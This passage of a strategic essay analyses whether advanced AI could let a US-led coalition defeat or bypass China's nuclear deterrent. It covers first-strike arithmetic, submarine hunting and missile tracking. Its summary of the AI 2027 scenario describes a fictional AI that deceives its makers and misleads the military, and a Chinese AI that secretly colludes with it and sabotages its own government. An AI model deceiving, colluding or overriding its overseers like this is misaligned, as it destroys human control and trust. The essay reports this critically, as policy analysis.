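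On this second problem, Mitre cited the political scientist Michael Horowitz and said that the history of military innovation suggests adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. If that holds for AGI, a lead of a few months would matter less than advocates of racing hope, because a rival with well-organised armed forces could make better use of slightly worse AI.

Mitre mainly analyzes risks, and he saw a sudden, decisive weapon as a problem for the world. But in the video version of his testimony, he also urged the US government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to plan for the possibility that China gets ahead.

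Two of his RAND colleagues, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), have since argued in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* that an all-out race is dangerous for the United States when it rests on the belief that the winner will gain an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. They propose instead to make America's AI industry better able to survive attacks, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also consider a bid for dominance dangerous and expect rivals to sabotage it.

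### Nuclear deterrence in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional race between an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They present the story as a forecast, not a recommendation.

In the August 2027 chapter of the scenario AI 2027, AI is doing most of the research on its own successors, and China is two months behind. American defence officials start to take seriously possibilities that were hypothetical a year before. They ask "What if AI undermines nuclear deterrence?" and whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against hacking. Diplomats wonder whether America and China could avoid nuclear war if AI threatened to overturn deterrence, and what an arms control treaty would look like. In the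 end, officials prefer to extend America's lead.

These are questions, so the grade is conditional. They also show how a government might move from worrying about deterrence to racing harder. The officials reason much as Aschenbrenner does, but the story is not meant as an endorsement of that reasoning.

The story then splits, because OpenBrain's newest AI appears to be working against its makers. In one ending, the company keeps using it. The AI and its successor deceive everyone, and by 2028 the successor has persuaded the American military that China is building terrifying weapons and preparing an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It offers better weapons in response. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest these might include a fleet of perhaps a few thousand undersea drones that would find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack all at once "to neutralize a second-strike".

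This is more specific than anything on Aschenbrenner's list. It addresses the problem that an attacker has to track every submarine at once. China has about six missile submarines, so a few thousand drones would mean hundreds for each. The drones would still need a way to detect a quiet submarine, and the footnote doesn't describe one.

The passage comes close to claiming that one country could disarm the other, but it is fairer to read the claim as conditional. It covers submarines but not missiles in silos or on trucks, and Kokotajlo and colleagues call the list a set of ideas. In their story, neither country disarms the other. Both build new missile interceptors, but also missiles that are harder to intercept, so neither clearly gains. Even the deceitful AI holds back from an open coup at first, partly because humans still have nuclear weapons.

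In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer, then regains a small lead. By February 2028 the new AI is advising the president and sets out three options: do nothing and let China overtake the United States, make a deal, or race until America can "crush them militarily" or destroy them from within. The president chooses to race.

Only the first half of that last option requires defeating missiles, since a country that can still destroy New York hasn't been crushed. The grade is therefore "implied". But the adviser also warns that China is already making vague threats, and that it might realise what is happening and go to war first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. So deterrence is still working when the president decides. He is betting that China won't fight, or that he can make a deal before a war turns nuclear.

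The president's slogan for this policy is "We win, they lose", and a footnote credits the investor Marc Andreessen, who proposed it as a strategy for AI. Ronald Reagan used almost the same words about the Cold War in the 1970s. The Soviet Union still had its nuclear weapons when it lost the Cold War.

In this ending, the United States prevails without disabling China's missiles. China has put its own superintelligent AI into its armed forces, and that AI secretly makes a deal with the American one. Around 2030 it sabotages the government's attempt to suppress mass protests, and a bloodless coup follows. China's leaders never have occasion to use their nuclear weapons, and the AI might have stopped them if they had tried. Few other accounts explain how AI could make a nuclear deterrent irrelevant without finding or destroying any weapons. As a strategy, though, this approach depends on the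 rival giving a disloyal AI control of its armed forces.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't endorse either ending. They write that many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like the second ending, and they ask those people to clarify by publishing a scenario of about ten pages. If Kokotajlo and colleagues are right about the companies, people there should be able to explain what happens to China's missiles between February 2028 and the coup.

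### Advocates and analysts

| Text | Purpose | Passage | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's article, July 2024 | Advocates a race | A US-led coalition ensures that democratic AI prevails | None |
| The Commission's recommendation, November 2024 | Advocates a race | A programme like the Manhattan Project acquires AGI | None |
| Mitre, March 2025 | Warns, with some advocacy | AGI may allow a cyber strike that prevents cyber retaliation | None, narrowly |
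| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Forecasts | Officials ask whether AI undermines nuclear deterrence | Conditional |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Forecasts | Undersea drones could neutralise a second strike | Conditional |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Forecasts | America could build enough of an advantage to crush China | Implied |
| White House, July 2025 | Advocates a race | The United States achieves global dominance in AI | None |

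The passages that involve the disarming claim all come from forecasters who recommend neither of the endings they wrote. Aschenbrenner is therefore still almost alone in both wanting the race and stating the claim. His views may be common among people who write less, but these texts aren't evidence of that.

### Why the official goals leave out nuclear weapons

The simplest explanation for why Altman and the Commission don't list disarming a nuclear rival among their goals is that they weren't writing about nuclear weapons. Altman was making the case for data centres to newspaper readers, and the Commission wanted money for a research programme. Plans for the AI industry don't usually cover nuclear strategy. Still, if AI could disarm a nuclear rival, that would be the most important fact about the race, so the omission needs some explaining.

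Perhaps officials had not thought about it much. This explanation has the most evidence, all of it indirect. In November 2025, four months after the Action Plan, Lalwani and Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that experts on AI and experts on nuclear weapons urgently needed to start talking to each other. Lalwani had been director for technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council, so she was well placed to know how rarely the two groups met. Mitre's advice that the government "should" look for wonder weapons also suggests he thought it wasn't doing enough to find them.

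But officials had heard part of the argument, that AI might produce a decisive weapon, before the Action Plan came out. Besides the senators in March, Mitre briefed an audience in June for Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a Pentagon programme that brings outside research to military commands. In SMA's summary of the talk, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he compares AGI to a team of geniuses working together, much as Amodei does. Aschenbrenner's essay had also been circulating for a year. Mitre's leading example was hacking, however, so his listeners may well not have thought about submarines.

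Others may have considered the disarming claim and not believed it. In 2025 RAND ran a series of crisis exercises on how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants' advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting edge wanted a more aggressive response, even one that bypassed the government's usual procedures. Evidently other participants did not expect such an edge. This is modest evidence of disbelief, because a lasting edge is a much weaker idea than the disarming claim, and people may advise differently in an exercise than they would in office.

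It is also possible that officials believed the claim but thought it too provocative to publish. However, the White House doesn't seem to have chosen its words to reassure Beijing, since it used "global dominance" and "unchallenged". One small sign of softening is that the government's website for the *AI Action Plan* promises "economic and security benefits", where the plan itself promises economic and military benefits, but this could easily be ordinary editing.

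The subject is not off limits within the American military either. Marine Corps University Press published the article in which Zweibelson gave his own opinion that nuclear weapons might not deter the first nation to reach AGI. Private writers can have a reason to stay silent too, as Aschenbrenner admitted to Patel.

Caution may better explain why no official text rejects the claim. Successive American governments have avoided saying publicly whether they accept mutual vulnerability with China, a practice that predates any concern about AGI. Some officials worry that accepting it would encourage China to take more risks in Asia and would alarm allies such as Japan. If the White House had written in an AI plan that China's missiles would still protect its homeland, it would have unintentionally settled the question.

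Public documents can't show what the US government assumes in secret. It has said openly that it keeps significant counterforce capabilities, so it would be surprising if nobody at the Pentagon had studied whether AI could help find mobile launchers. But planners study many things that never become policy, and a secret study could just as well have concluded that AI won't help enough.

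## Does the strategy need to defeat China's nuclear arsenal?

The answer depends on what the coalition would use its military superiority to do. Amodei's phrase "match and outclass" covers at least four tasks:

- defending democracies that come under attack
- deterring attacks before they start
- containing China, so that it gains less influence abroad
- compelling China to accept the coalition's terms, or even to give up its own advanced AI.

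Democracies have held off, deterred and contained nuclear-armed states before, and a lead in AI could help them do so with China even if its missiles still worked. Compelling a nuclear power to give up something it considers vital is much harder, and no one has clearly done it. To do that, the coalition would have to disarm China or find a way around its arsenal.

In September 2026, Bauschard complained that Amodei asserts that an AI lead would bring military domination without showing how. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. He would ask whether the advantage helps attack or defence, whether it can beat countermeasures, whether an army can deploy it at scale, and whether it would outlast the next model release. Jeffrey Ding made a similar complaint in ChinAI, comparing Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma. According to *The Real Stakes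 of the AI Race*, no government or company has a clear idea of what winning would look like.

According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the case for racing takes for granted that AI could give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined that term in 2014 for superiority great enough to allow "complete world domination". An analyst of Chinese technology, writing for the Lowy Institute, found the term useful for understanding Silicon Valley's views but doubted that anyone would gain such an advantage over China.

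Bauschard's questions are much easier to answer if the goal is defence rather than domination. A plan to give Taiwan better drones would answer most of them, and he agrees that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression and protect themselves. A coalition that meant to dominate China would have to answer all of them and also explain how it would deal with China's nuclear missiles.

### Defending, deterring and containing a nuclear power

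Ukraine has held off a country with about seven times as many usable warheads as China. By November 2025, Russia had not conquered Ukraine and nobody had used a nuclear weapon. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, counted both as important successes for the West. Russia's arsenal still made a difference. Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Some commentators think Russia was bluffing and that its threats kept the West from helping Ukraine win.

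A coalition defending Taiwan would probably face the same problem. It could sink an invasion fleet, but it might hesitate to bomb airfields and missile bases on the Chinese mainland. According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of crises between nuclear powers, a state can use conventional force to make a nuclear rival back down if it can win while limiting the area, targets, scale and length of the fighting, and if its own second-strike capability is strong enough to deter the rival from escalating. Only five of the thirteen attempts since 1958 worked, though two of the other eight were part of the war in Ukraine, which had not ended at the time of the study.

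The United States easily meets the second condition, but AI-driven weapons might make the first harder to meet. According to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Drones that hunted DF-26 launchers to protect American bases in the Pacific would also be hunting part of China's nuclear force, and Beijing might not believe that the coalition intended only a conventional war.

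Conventional superiority may matter more for deterrence when nuclear deterrence is working well, because two states that are each confident neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight a smaller one. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. Elbridge Colby, who has since become the Pentagon's policy chief, warned in 2021 that China could seize Taiwan with the forces it has nearby, and that others might then decide that reversing the seizure was too difficult, costly and risky. As China's arsenal grows, an American threat to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan becomes less believable. Drones that could stop an invasion would make that threat unnecessary, because the coalition would only have to persuade Beijing that the invasion would fail.

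Containment depends even less on defeating missiles, as the Cold War showed. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and China has retaliated with its own export restrictions, such as those on rare earths, without threatening nuclear war. Most of what Amodei and Anthropic want from containment is similarly economic, such as chip controls and customers for American AI. But Amodei also hopes the coalition could limit how autocracies use AI for repression. That is closer to compulsion, because the Chinese government would have to change how it rules its own citizens.

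### Why compelling China is different

Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which tries to stop a rival from doing something, from what he called compellence, which tries to make it do something. Compellence is generally harder. A deterred government can pretend it never meant to attack, but one that gives in to a demand usually does so in public and has to wonder what the next demand will be.

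Two crises between India and Pakistan illustrate the difference. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts on India's side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them back without crossing the line, and Pakistan announced on 4 July that it would withdraw the rest. In December 2001, after gunmen attacked India's parliament, India mobilised its army and demanded that Pakistan stop supporting militants and hand over twenty wanted men. India had no limited operation that would achieve this, and Pakistan largely held out. The nuclear balance was much the same in both crises, but soldiers can retake territory far more easily than they can make a government abandon a policy.

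How hard it would be to compel China depends on the demand. China might accept common safety tests without any threat, because it would gain from them too. A cap on its computing power would be a much larger concession. If it gave up advanced AI altogether, it would depend on the goodwill of foreigners who, by Amodei's account, could consistently outsmart it.

If China refused to give up advanced AI, the coalition could tighten its sanctions, which China might endure for years, or bomb Chinese data centres. A single limited raid might succeed, since China would have to either accept the loss or escalate against a country that can destroy it. But China would still have its engineers and factories, and a strong reason to rebuild underground. To stop it, the coalition would have to attack repeatedly or put inspectors inside the country. Each round would look more like a war for the Chinese government's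 survival, and China's nuclear threats would be most believable in such a war.

If AI could defeat nuclear weapons, the demand that China give up advanced AI would be easier to enforce but harder for China to accept. A China without the best AI would be poorer and weaker, but it would still be safe from invasion as long as AI could not defeat its nuclear weapons. If AI could defeat them, giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up its deterrent, and China would presumably resist as hard as it would resist nuclear disarmament. The United States has pressed North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons for more than thirty years, with far greater superiority than it has over China, and North Korea has kept building them.

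### Does nuclear superiority help?

Scholars have argued for decades about whether a state with a larger nuclear arsenal can coerce a nuclear rival. Winter-Levy summarised the view of Schelling and Jervis that it mostly can't once each side can destroy the other, because resolve then matters more than the number of weapons. A direct threat to launch a suicidal attack is not credible, but a state can make "threats that leave something to chance", for example by putting troops where the fighting might get out of control.

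Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argued that the number of warheads matters because some nuclear wars would be worse than others, and the state that would suffer less can accept a higher risk. He examined 52 pairings of states in 20 crises where both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*. They studied more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 that demanded some change from the target. Threats from nuclear states succeeded no more often than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann explained that such threats work best when a state can seize what it wants or hurt the other side without much harm to itself, and nuclear weapons are bad for both purposes.

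The two findings may be compatible, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2014) pointed out. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear states with non-nuclear states, while Kroenig compared nuclear states with one another. Crises also work in different ways, according to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), so studies of different cases will tend to disagree.

Kroenig's finding looks the shakier of the two, though. Higgins re-analysed his data in *Survivability not Superiority* and called the result "extremely unrobust", because it disappeared under other reasonable ways of classifying the cases and building the statistical model. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, the nuclear strategy specialist Charles Glaser argued that Kroenig had not overcome the older case against superiority. That case is that a president who expects to lose fifty cities is unlikely to feel bold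 because the enemy would lose a hundred.

Downes and Glaser (2024) argued in a draft paper, *Compelling with the Bomb?*, that most of the crises in these studies involved no nuclear threat at all. They counted only cases where a state demanded a change and threatened, in words or actions, to use nuclear weapons, and found ten since 1945. The three that worked were US threats against Japan after Hiroshima and against the Soviet Union over its missiles in Cuba, and a Soviet threat against China in 1969. In the draft, and in the version they published in June 2026, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, they argue that superiority helps mainly when the threat comes as a surprise. States that see a nuclear threat coming either avoid the crisis or enter it determined to hold out. A government that learned mid-crisis that its submarines had become visible would be in roughly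 the same position as one surprised by a threat.

The dispute over superiority matters most if AI could neutralize only part of China's arsenal. If AI cut the number of Chinese warheads that could reach America from several hundred to 30, Kroenig's reasoning implies that the coalition could then press China considerably harder. Schelling's and Jervis's reasoning implies that little would change, because the ruin of 30 cities would still outweigh any possible gain.

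The United States was in roughly this position during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to *China's Nuclear Rise* (Wieninger, 2025), it could launch about 3,000 warheads, and the Soviet Union could retaliate with only 30. Kennedy got the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, but he promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. He didn't ask the Soviets to give up the missiles they kept at home, and it is hard to imagine that they would have agreed.

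### 1945, 1969 and 1991

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States had a rival that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, as it would under the disarming claim. The United States gained surprisingly little from this advantage. The Soviet Union helped communist governments take power across Eastern Europe, rejected the Baruch Plan and built its own bomb. Downes and Glaser list ten threats, none of which targeted Moscow in those years. They class the American nuclear signals during the Berlin blockade as deterrence. They also knew of no case in which a state made concessions before being threatened.

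The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. By the government's later figures, the United States had about 50 bombs in 1948, and its planners feared that the Soviet army could overrun Western Europe in response to an attack. American leaders also held back for political reasons, as Winter-Levy told Rodriguez. They doubted that the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike, and they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. A coalition of democracies would presumably hesitate for similar reasons. The monopoly is therefore good evidence that a state may be unable to compel a rival that has no nuclear weapons, but weak evidence about what concessions a determined government could have won, because Washington never seriously tried.

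In 1969, after fighting with China on their shared border, the Soviet Union threatened to attack Chinese nuclear sites. Soviet bombers practised on mock-ups of the sites, and Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a strike. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had few means of hitting back. It agreed to return to talks about the border but kept its nuclear programme. According to Downes and Glaser, even Sechser and Fuhrmann, who generally doubt that nuclear threats work, concede that this one was a success, though a "feeble" one.

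Amodei models the best outcome on the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991, when it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. The warheads couldn't save it because no foreign army was attacking. Economic failure, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and independence movements in the republics brought it down from within. American pressure may have contributed, but historians disagree about how much. So the coalition could win its contest with China without defeating China's nuclear arsenal.

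The entente couldn't plan on a collapse like the Soviet Union's. Containment took more than forty years, very few people in Washington predicted how it would end, and the Chinese Communist Party has studied the Soviet collapse closely to avoid repeating it. The result also didn't last. Russia inherited the arsenal, recovered, and since 2022 has used nuclear threats to discourage Western help for Ukraine. If 1991 is to be "eternal", something has to stop a later Chinese government from doing the same, and the most obvious way is to take away its nuclear weapons.

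### How good a first strike would have to be

Kristensen and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that China had about 620 warheads, some of them for missiles it was still deploying. If we round this to 600 and assume China has had time to make them all ready, an attacker who destroys 99 per cent leaves 6. If missile defences then stop 90 per cent of those, 0.6 warheads land on average.

Even if fewer than one warhead lands on average, the attacker runs a large risk. Each warhead has a 1 in 100 chance of surviving the strike and then a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the defences, so its chance of landing is 1 in 1,000. If these outcomes are independent across warheads, the chance that none of the 600 lands is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent, which leaves a 45 per cent risk that at least one does. The Pentagon expects China to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030, and with 1,000 the risk would be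 63 per cent.

To bring the risk of any warhead landing below 1 per cent, the attacker would have to cut each warhead's chance of landing to about 1 in 60,000. If the defences still stopped 90 per cent, the first strike could miss only one warhead in 6,000. China has about 600, so the attacker would need to be almost certain of destroying every one.

A surprise attack in peacetime would be easier, because few of China's warheads would be on missiles. Kristensen (2026) put the number at about 34, with considerable uncertainty. If China could fire only those, the same attack would carry a 3 per cent risk. But the attacker would also have to stop China from loading any of the others afterwards, and peacetime is when a leader has the least reason to gamble.

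The calculation's least realistic assumption is probably that each warhead's fate is independent. Twelve missiles on one submarine sink or survive together, and a defence system with a software flaw might miss everything. In every row of the table, an average of 0.6 warheads land, and the rows differ only in how failures are linked. For simplicity, each submarine missile carries one warhead.

| What might go wrong | Chance that any warhead lands | Average number that land, if any do |
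|---|---|---|
| Each of 600 warheads has its own 1 in 1,000 chance of landing | 45% | 1.3 |
| A submarine with 12 warheads has a 50% chance of escaping, and the defences stop each warhead 90% of the time | 36% | 1.7 |
| The same submarine may escape, and the defences have a 90% chance of stopping everything and a 10% chance of stopping nothing | 5% | 12 |
| The strike is perfect unless China gets warning, which has a 1% chance, and launches all 600, of which the defences stop 90% | 1% | 60 |

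When failures are linked, retaliation is less likely but far more destructive if it happens. In the bottom row, the attacker has reduced the risk of retaliation to 1 per cent, but that retaliation would involve 60 nuclear explosions.

Linked failures are also harder to measure. Engineers can test an interceptor hundreds of times to learn how often it misses, but they can't test whether they have overlooked a submarine or whether a spy has told Beijing the date of the attack. The chance of either could easily be 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and the attacker would have no reliable way to know.

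### How much risk a leader would accept

Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, reckoned that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed a 95 per cent chance to feel reassured. McGeorge Bundy, formerly Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1983 that an attacker needed a kill rate "very near 100 per cent" to be safe.

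Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, cites both men to explain how China deterred much stronger enemies with a small and vulnerable arsenal. China relied on what he calls first-strike uncertainty, meaning that an enemy could not be sure of destroying the whole arsenal. He disagrees with scholars who said China had no deterrent, and also with those who thought any doubt would do, because he thinks some uncertainty is too small to deter anyone. Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) models a Soviet strike on China in 1984 and American strikes in 2000 and 2010. It finds that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" in each case, and concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. China lived with that risk for decades without being attacked, though nobody can prove that fear of retaliation was the reason.

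A 45 per cent risk of losing a city is far too high for a president who wants better terms on AI. Beijing would know this and find the threat hard to believe, so it would be of little use for compelling China in peacetime. But a president convinced that China was about to launch might otherwise face several hundred warheads, and an attack that left an average of 0.6 could look like the least bad choice. A leader who believed China was months from an AI that could disarm America might reason the same way. Leaders also differ in temperament and in how far they trust advisers who say a plan will work.

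### Ways round the arsenal

The coalition might instead try to outgrow China. Amodei thinks AI may allow sustained economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year. The American economy is now roughly one and a half times the size of China's at market exchange rates. If it grew by 15 per cent a year while China's grew by 5 per cent, it would be fifteen times as large after about 25 years. It is already roughly fifteen times as large as Russia's, and the United States has not been able to dictate to Russia. Faster growth would still help the coalition attract other countries and outspend China on conventional forces.

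The democracies could also call China's nuclear bluff, as Amodei fears an autocracy might do to them. This could work in a fight over Taiwan or the South China Sea. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine wasn't marching on Moscow, and calling China's bluff would be least useful for making it give up advanced AI.

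The coalition could also try to change China from within by getting AI past its censors, which would give the government no clear moment for a nuclear response. This is probably the most promising way around the arsenal, but also the hardest to control. The coalition couldn't choose when the government changed or who held its 600 warheads during the transition. When the Soviet Union broke up, its long-range nuclear weapons were in four newly independent countries, and Russia did not get the last of them back until 1996. Slow political change might also come too late to matter if powerful AI is only a year or two away.

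Finally, the coalition could rely on better defence alone and never strike first. If China launched 600 warheads and the defences stopped 90 per cent, 60 would land. Five layers of defence, each stopping 90 per cent of whatever reached it, would bring the risk of even one landing below 1 per cent. This only holds if the layers fail independently, which they wouldn't if they shared radars or software. China could also build more missiles while the coalition built the defences. Defences against drones and hacking don't have to be nearly as good, because a drone that gets through doesn't destroy a city. They would protect Taiwan and American computer networks without threatening China's deterrent, but they wouldn't make Beijing accept the coalition's terms.

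## Could advanced AI do what these texts describe?

Advanced AI probably could not do what these texts describe against a nuclear power that is only a year or two behind in AI, though this is less certain for some methods than for others. Apart from Amodei's influence operations, the proposals name five methods: finding submarines, tracking mobile missiles, intercepting missiles in flight, hacking the systems that control them, and using small drones for sabotage. Engineers and strategists have studied most of these for decades, so there is good evidence about their current limits, but much less about what an AI smarter than those engineers could do.

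### Why some scholars thought arsenals were already vulnerable

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, American political scientists, argued in 2017 that ordinary technological progress was making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. Their article, "The New Era of Counterforce", started much of the current debate, and they summarised it in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, hiding them, and having many of them. According to Lieber and Press, accurate warheads were defeating the silos, better sensors were making weapons harder to hide, and cuts since the Cold War had reduced their numbers.

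They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. At the 2017 rate, one warhead aimed at each of China's roughly 350 new silos would leave about 35 intact, and two at each would leave three or four, if one miss didn't make another more likely. The United States has enough deployed warheads to do this, and it wouldn't need AI. But China could launch its missiles as soon as it detected the attack, so the warheads might hit empty silos.

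Two attacks in 2025 gave the argument new support. Israel greatly reduced Iran's ability to launch ballistic missiles, and Ukraine struck Russia's strategic bombers at their bases. According to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, China's reliance on silos makes its near-term forces much more vulnerable to a disarming strike than its warhead numbers suggest. Bracken (2020) had already warned in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* that AI and better sensors were making mobile missiles easier to attack. Wermeling (2026) questions in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* whether America's own mobile launchers in the Pacific, which carry conventional missiles, could survive Chinese surveillance.

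None of these cases comes close to disarming a nuclear power. Iran's missiles were conventional and Israeli aircraft controlled much of the sky over Iran, yet Iran still fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. Lieber and Press concluded that states can still protect their arsenals, though they argued that this is getting harder and expected weaker states with small forces to struggle. That is a much weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's.

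Winter-Levy and Lalwani made the case against in a Foreign Affairs article and in an interview with Rodriguez published by 80,000 Hours. They think AI could help with every part of a first strike, but that the attacker would still need near-perfect results in each.

### Finding submarines

China and Russia keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, in seas they can defend with aircraft, mines and attack submarines. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) estimated that each country's patrol area covers about 3 million square kilometres, a little less than India.

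He imagined ten American attack submarines hunting five missile submarines there, and made almost every assumption in the hunters' favour. Each hunter detects anything within 10 kilometres, never raises a false alarm, knows which fifth of the area its target is in, and meets no resistance. If the targets stood still, the hunters would find them all in 63 days. But the targets move, sometimes into water that the hunters have already searched, so the hunters would need about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding any particular one. Their chance of finding all five would be about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180 days.

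A first strike requires knowing where all the submarines are at the same time. If AI extended the sensors' range from 10 kilometres to 100, the search would go ten times faster, and the hunters would have the same 77 per cent chance of finding all five submarines in 18 days instead of 180. To have a 99 per cent chance of finding all five within a day, they would need to search nearly 400 times faster than in Stefanick's example. They would also have to track each submarine they found until the strike.

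In Winter-Levy's most optimistic scenario, AI would combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors, radar satellites and underwater drones to pick out faint signs that people miss. Stefanick found that neural networks helped with submarine detection, especially when engineers combined them with models of ocean physics, but they still performed worse as the signal weakened relative to background noise. He also explained that too many false alarms can cause a tracking program to lose its target even with unlimited computing power, and that the remedy is better sensors or more of them. But the Pentagon cleared his paper for release in February 2024, and he was judging AI as a tool for reading sonar, not as a way to invent new sensors.

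Radar satellites look less promising for finding submarines than people sometimes claim. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculated that a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if the submarine's approximate location were already known. A submarine moving at 5 knots, 100 metres down, raises no detectable waves.

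An attacker could also track submarines with large numbers of drones. Stefanick considered a relay in which each drone follows a submarine for a while, then hands over to the next. If the drones can signal one another over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres of American patrol areas would take about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under repair. At the same spacing, China's patrol area would require 30,000, about ten times the few thousand that the characters in *AI 2027* might build. Automated factories could perhaps make that many, but China would be looking for them in waters close to its own bases, and any signal that carries 10 kilometres might also reveal the drone.

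The attacker could avoid most of the search by following each submarine from port. Lieber and Press note that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Experts disagree about whether it could do the same to China's submarines. The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* (2025), published by an Australian think tank, describes American dominance in submarine warfare as secure for the foreseeable future. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the advantage in quietness that it had over the Soviets. He quotes a retired senior American naval intelligence officer who testified in 2018 that Chinese submarines are not loud enough for the Navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis begins.

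Trailing China's ballistic missile submarines as they leave port still seems the most realistic threat to them, since there are only about six. Trailing them depends more on how many quiet attack submarines the United States has than on AI. The US Navy had 50 attack submarines in 2022, about half of them in the Pacific, and would badly need them for other jobs in a war over Taiwan. China can also send a submarine past its own seabed sensors to expose anything following it, or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers to distract the American ones.

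### What if undersea science went ten times faster?

All these estimates assume sensors similar to today's. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, that this may be a mistake. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, they write, the field would by 2040 have made a century's worth of progress, reaching roughly where it would otherwise have been in 2130.

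The US Navy is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its missiles for decades. The last should enter service in the early 2040s and retire in the 2080s. In this example, before that submarine's first patrol, sensing would already be about fifty years beyond where the normal pace of research would have taken it by the submarine's retirement. The navy could improve its equipment and tactics, but it couldn't easily redesign the hull or the reactor.

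Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not predict when it might happen. They say there is no sound way yet to project how much AI will speed up science. The example also works only if there is something left to discover. A century of research might reveal a trace that nobody now measures, or confirm that a slow, deep submarine leaves almost nothing to detect.

The paper's most concrete possibility is detecting submarines magnetically. A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors can measure such distortions very precisely, but they have to be kept very cold. AI is helping scientists look for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, which would make the sensors more practical at sea. Nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper came out in February 2026. Because the distortion weakens with the cube of distance,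 a sensor would have to be a thousand times more sensitive to detect a submarine from ten times as far away, and natural variations in the field would increasingly interfere. Better magnetic sensors would therefore be more useful on thousands of drones than on a few satellites.

Submarine designers would benefit from faster science too, but they would have to build new submarines or refit old ones. An attacker might only have to install new sensors, so a sudden advance could give the attacker an advantage for several years.

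### Tracking mobile missiles

To destroy missiles on trucks, an attacker has to find every truck, recognise it, and know where it is when the warhead arrives. A land-based missile takes up to about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China. In that time a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour could go 30 kilometres in any direction, putting it anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres. Hills and a lack of roads would shrink this area, as would firing the missile from closer by. According to Winter-Levy, most public models assume that the attacker simply bombards the area with nuclear warheads. If AI could shrink the area, the same arsenal could cover more trucks.

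Satellites with ordinary cameras can't watch continuously. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that daylight and clear skies coincide for only about 30 per cent of hours over land. Using 2021 weather records for four American bomber and submarine bases, they found that all four were visible at once for less than 1 per cent of the year.

Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud, but they used to be prohibitively expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. It could have taken detailed images of a given place 20 to 40 per cent of the time, with an average delay of seven minutes. Raising that to 75 per cent would have required 88 satellites, and each extra one would have cost around $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds 85-kilogram radar satellites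 for $5 million to $10 million each. Each covers only about a hundredth as much ground as the radars in the 2007 study, but Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small satellites could provide persistent coverage. A thousand ICEYE satellites would cost at most $10 billion, excluding launch. A rich attacker could therefore probably overcome the coverage problem, even without advanced AI.

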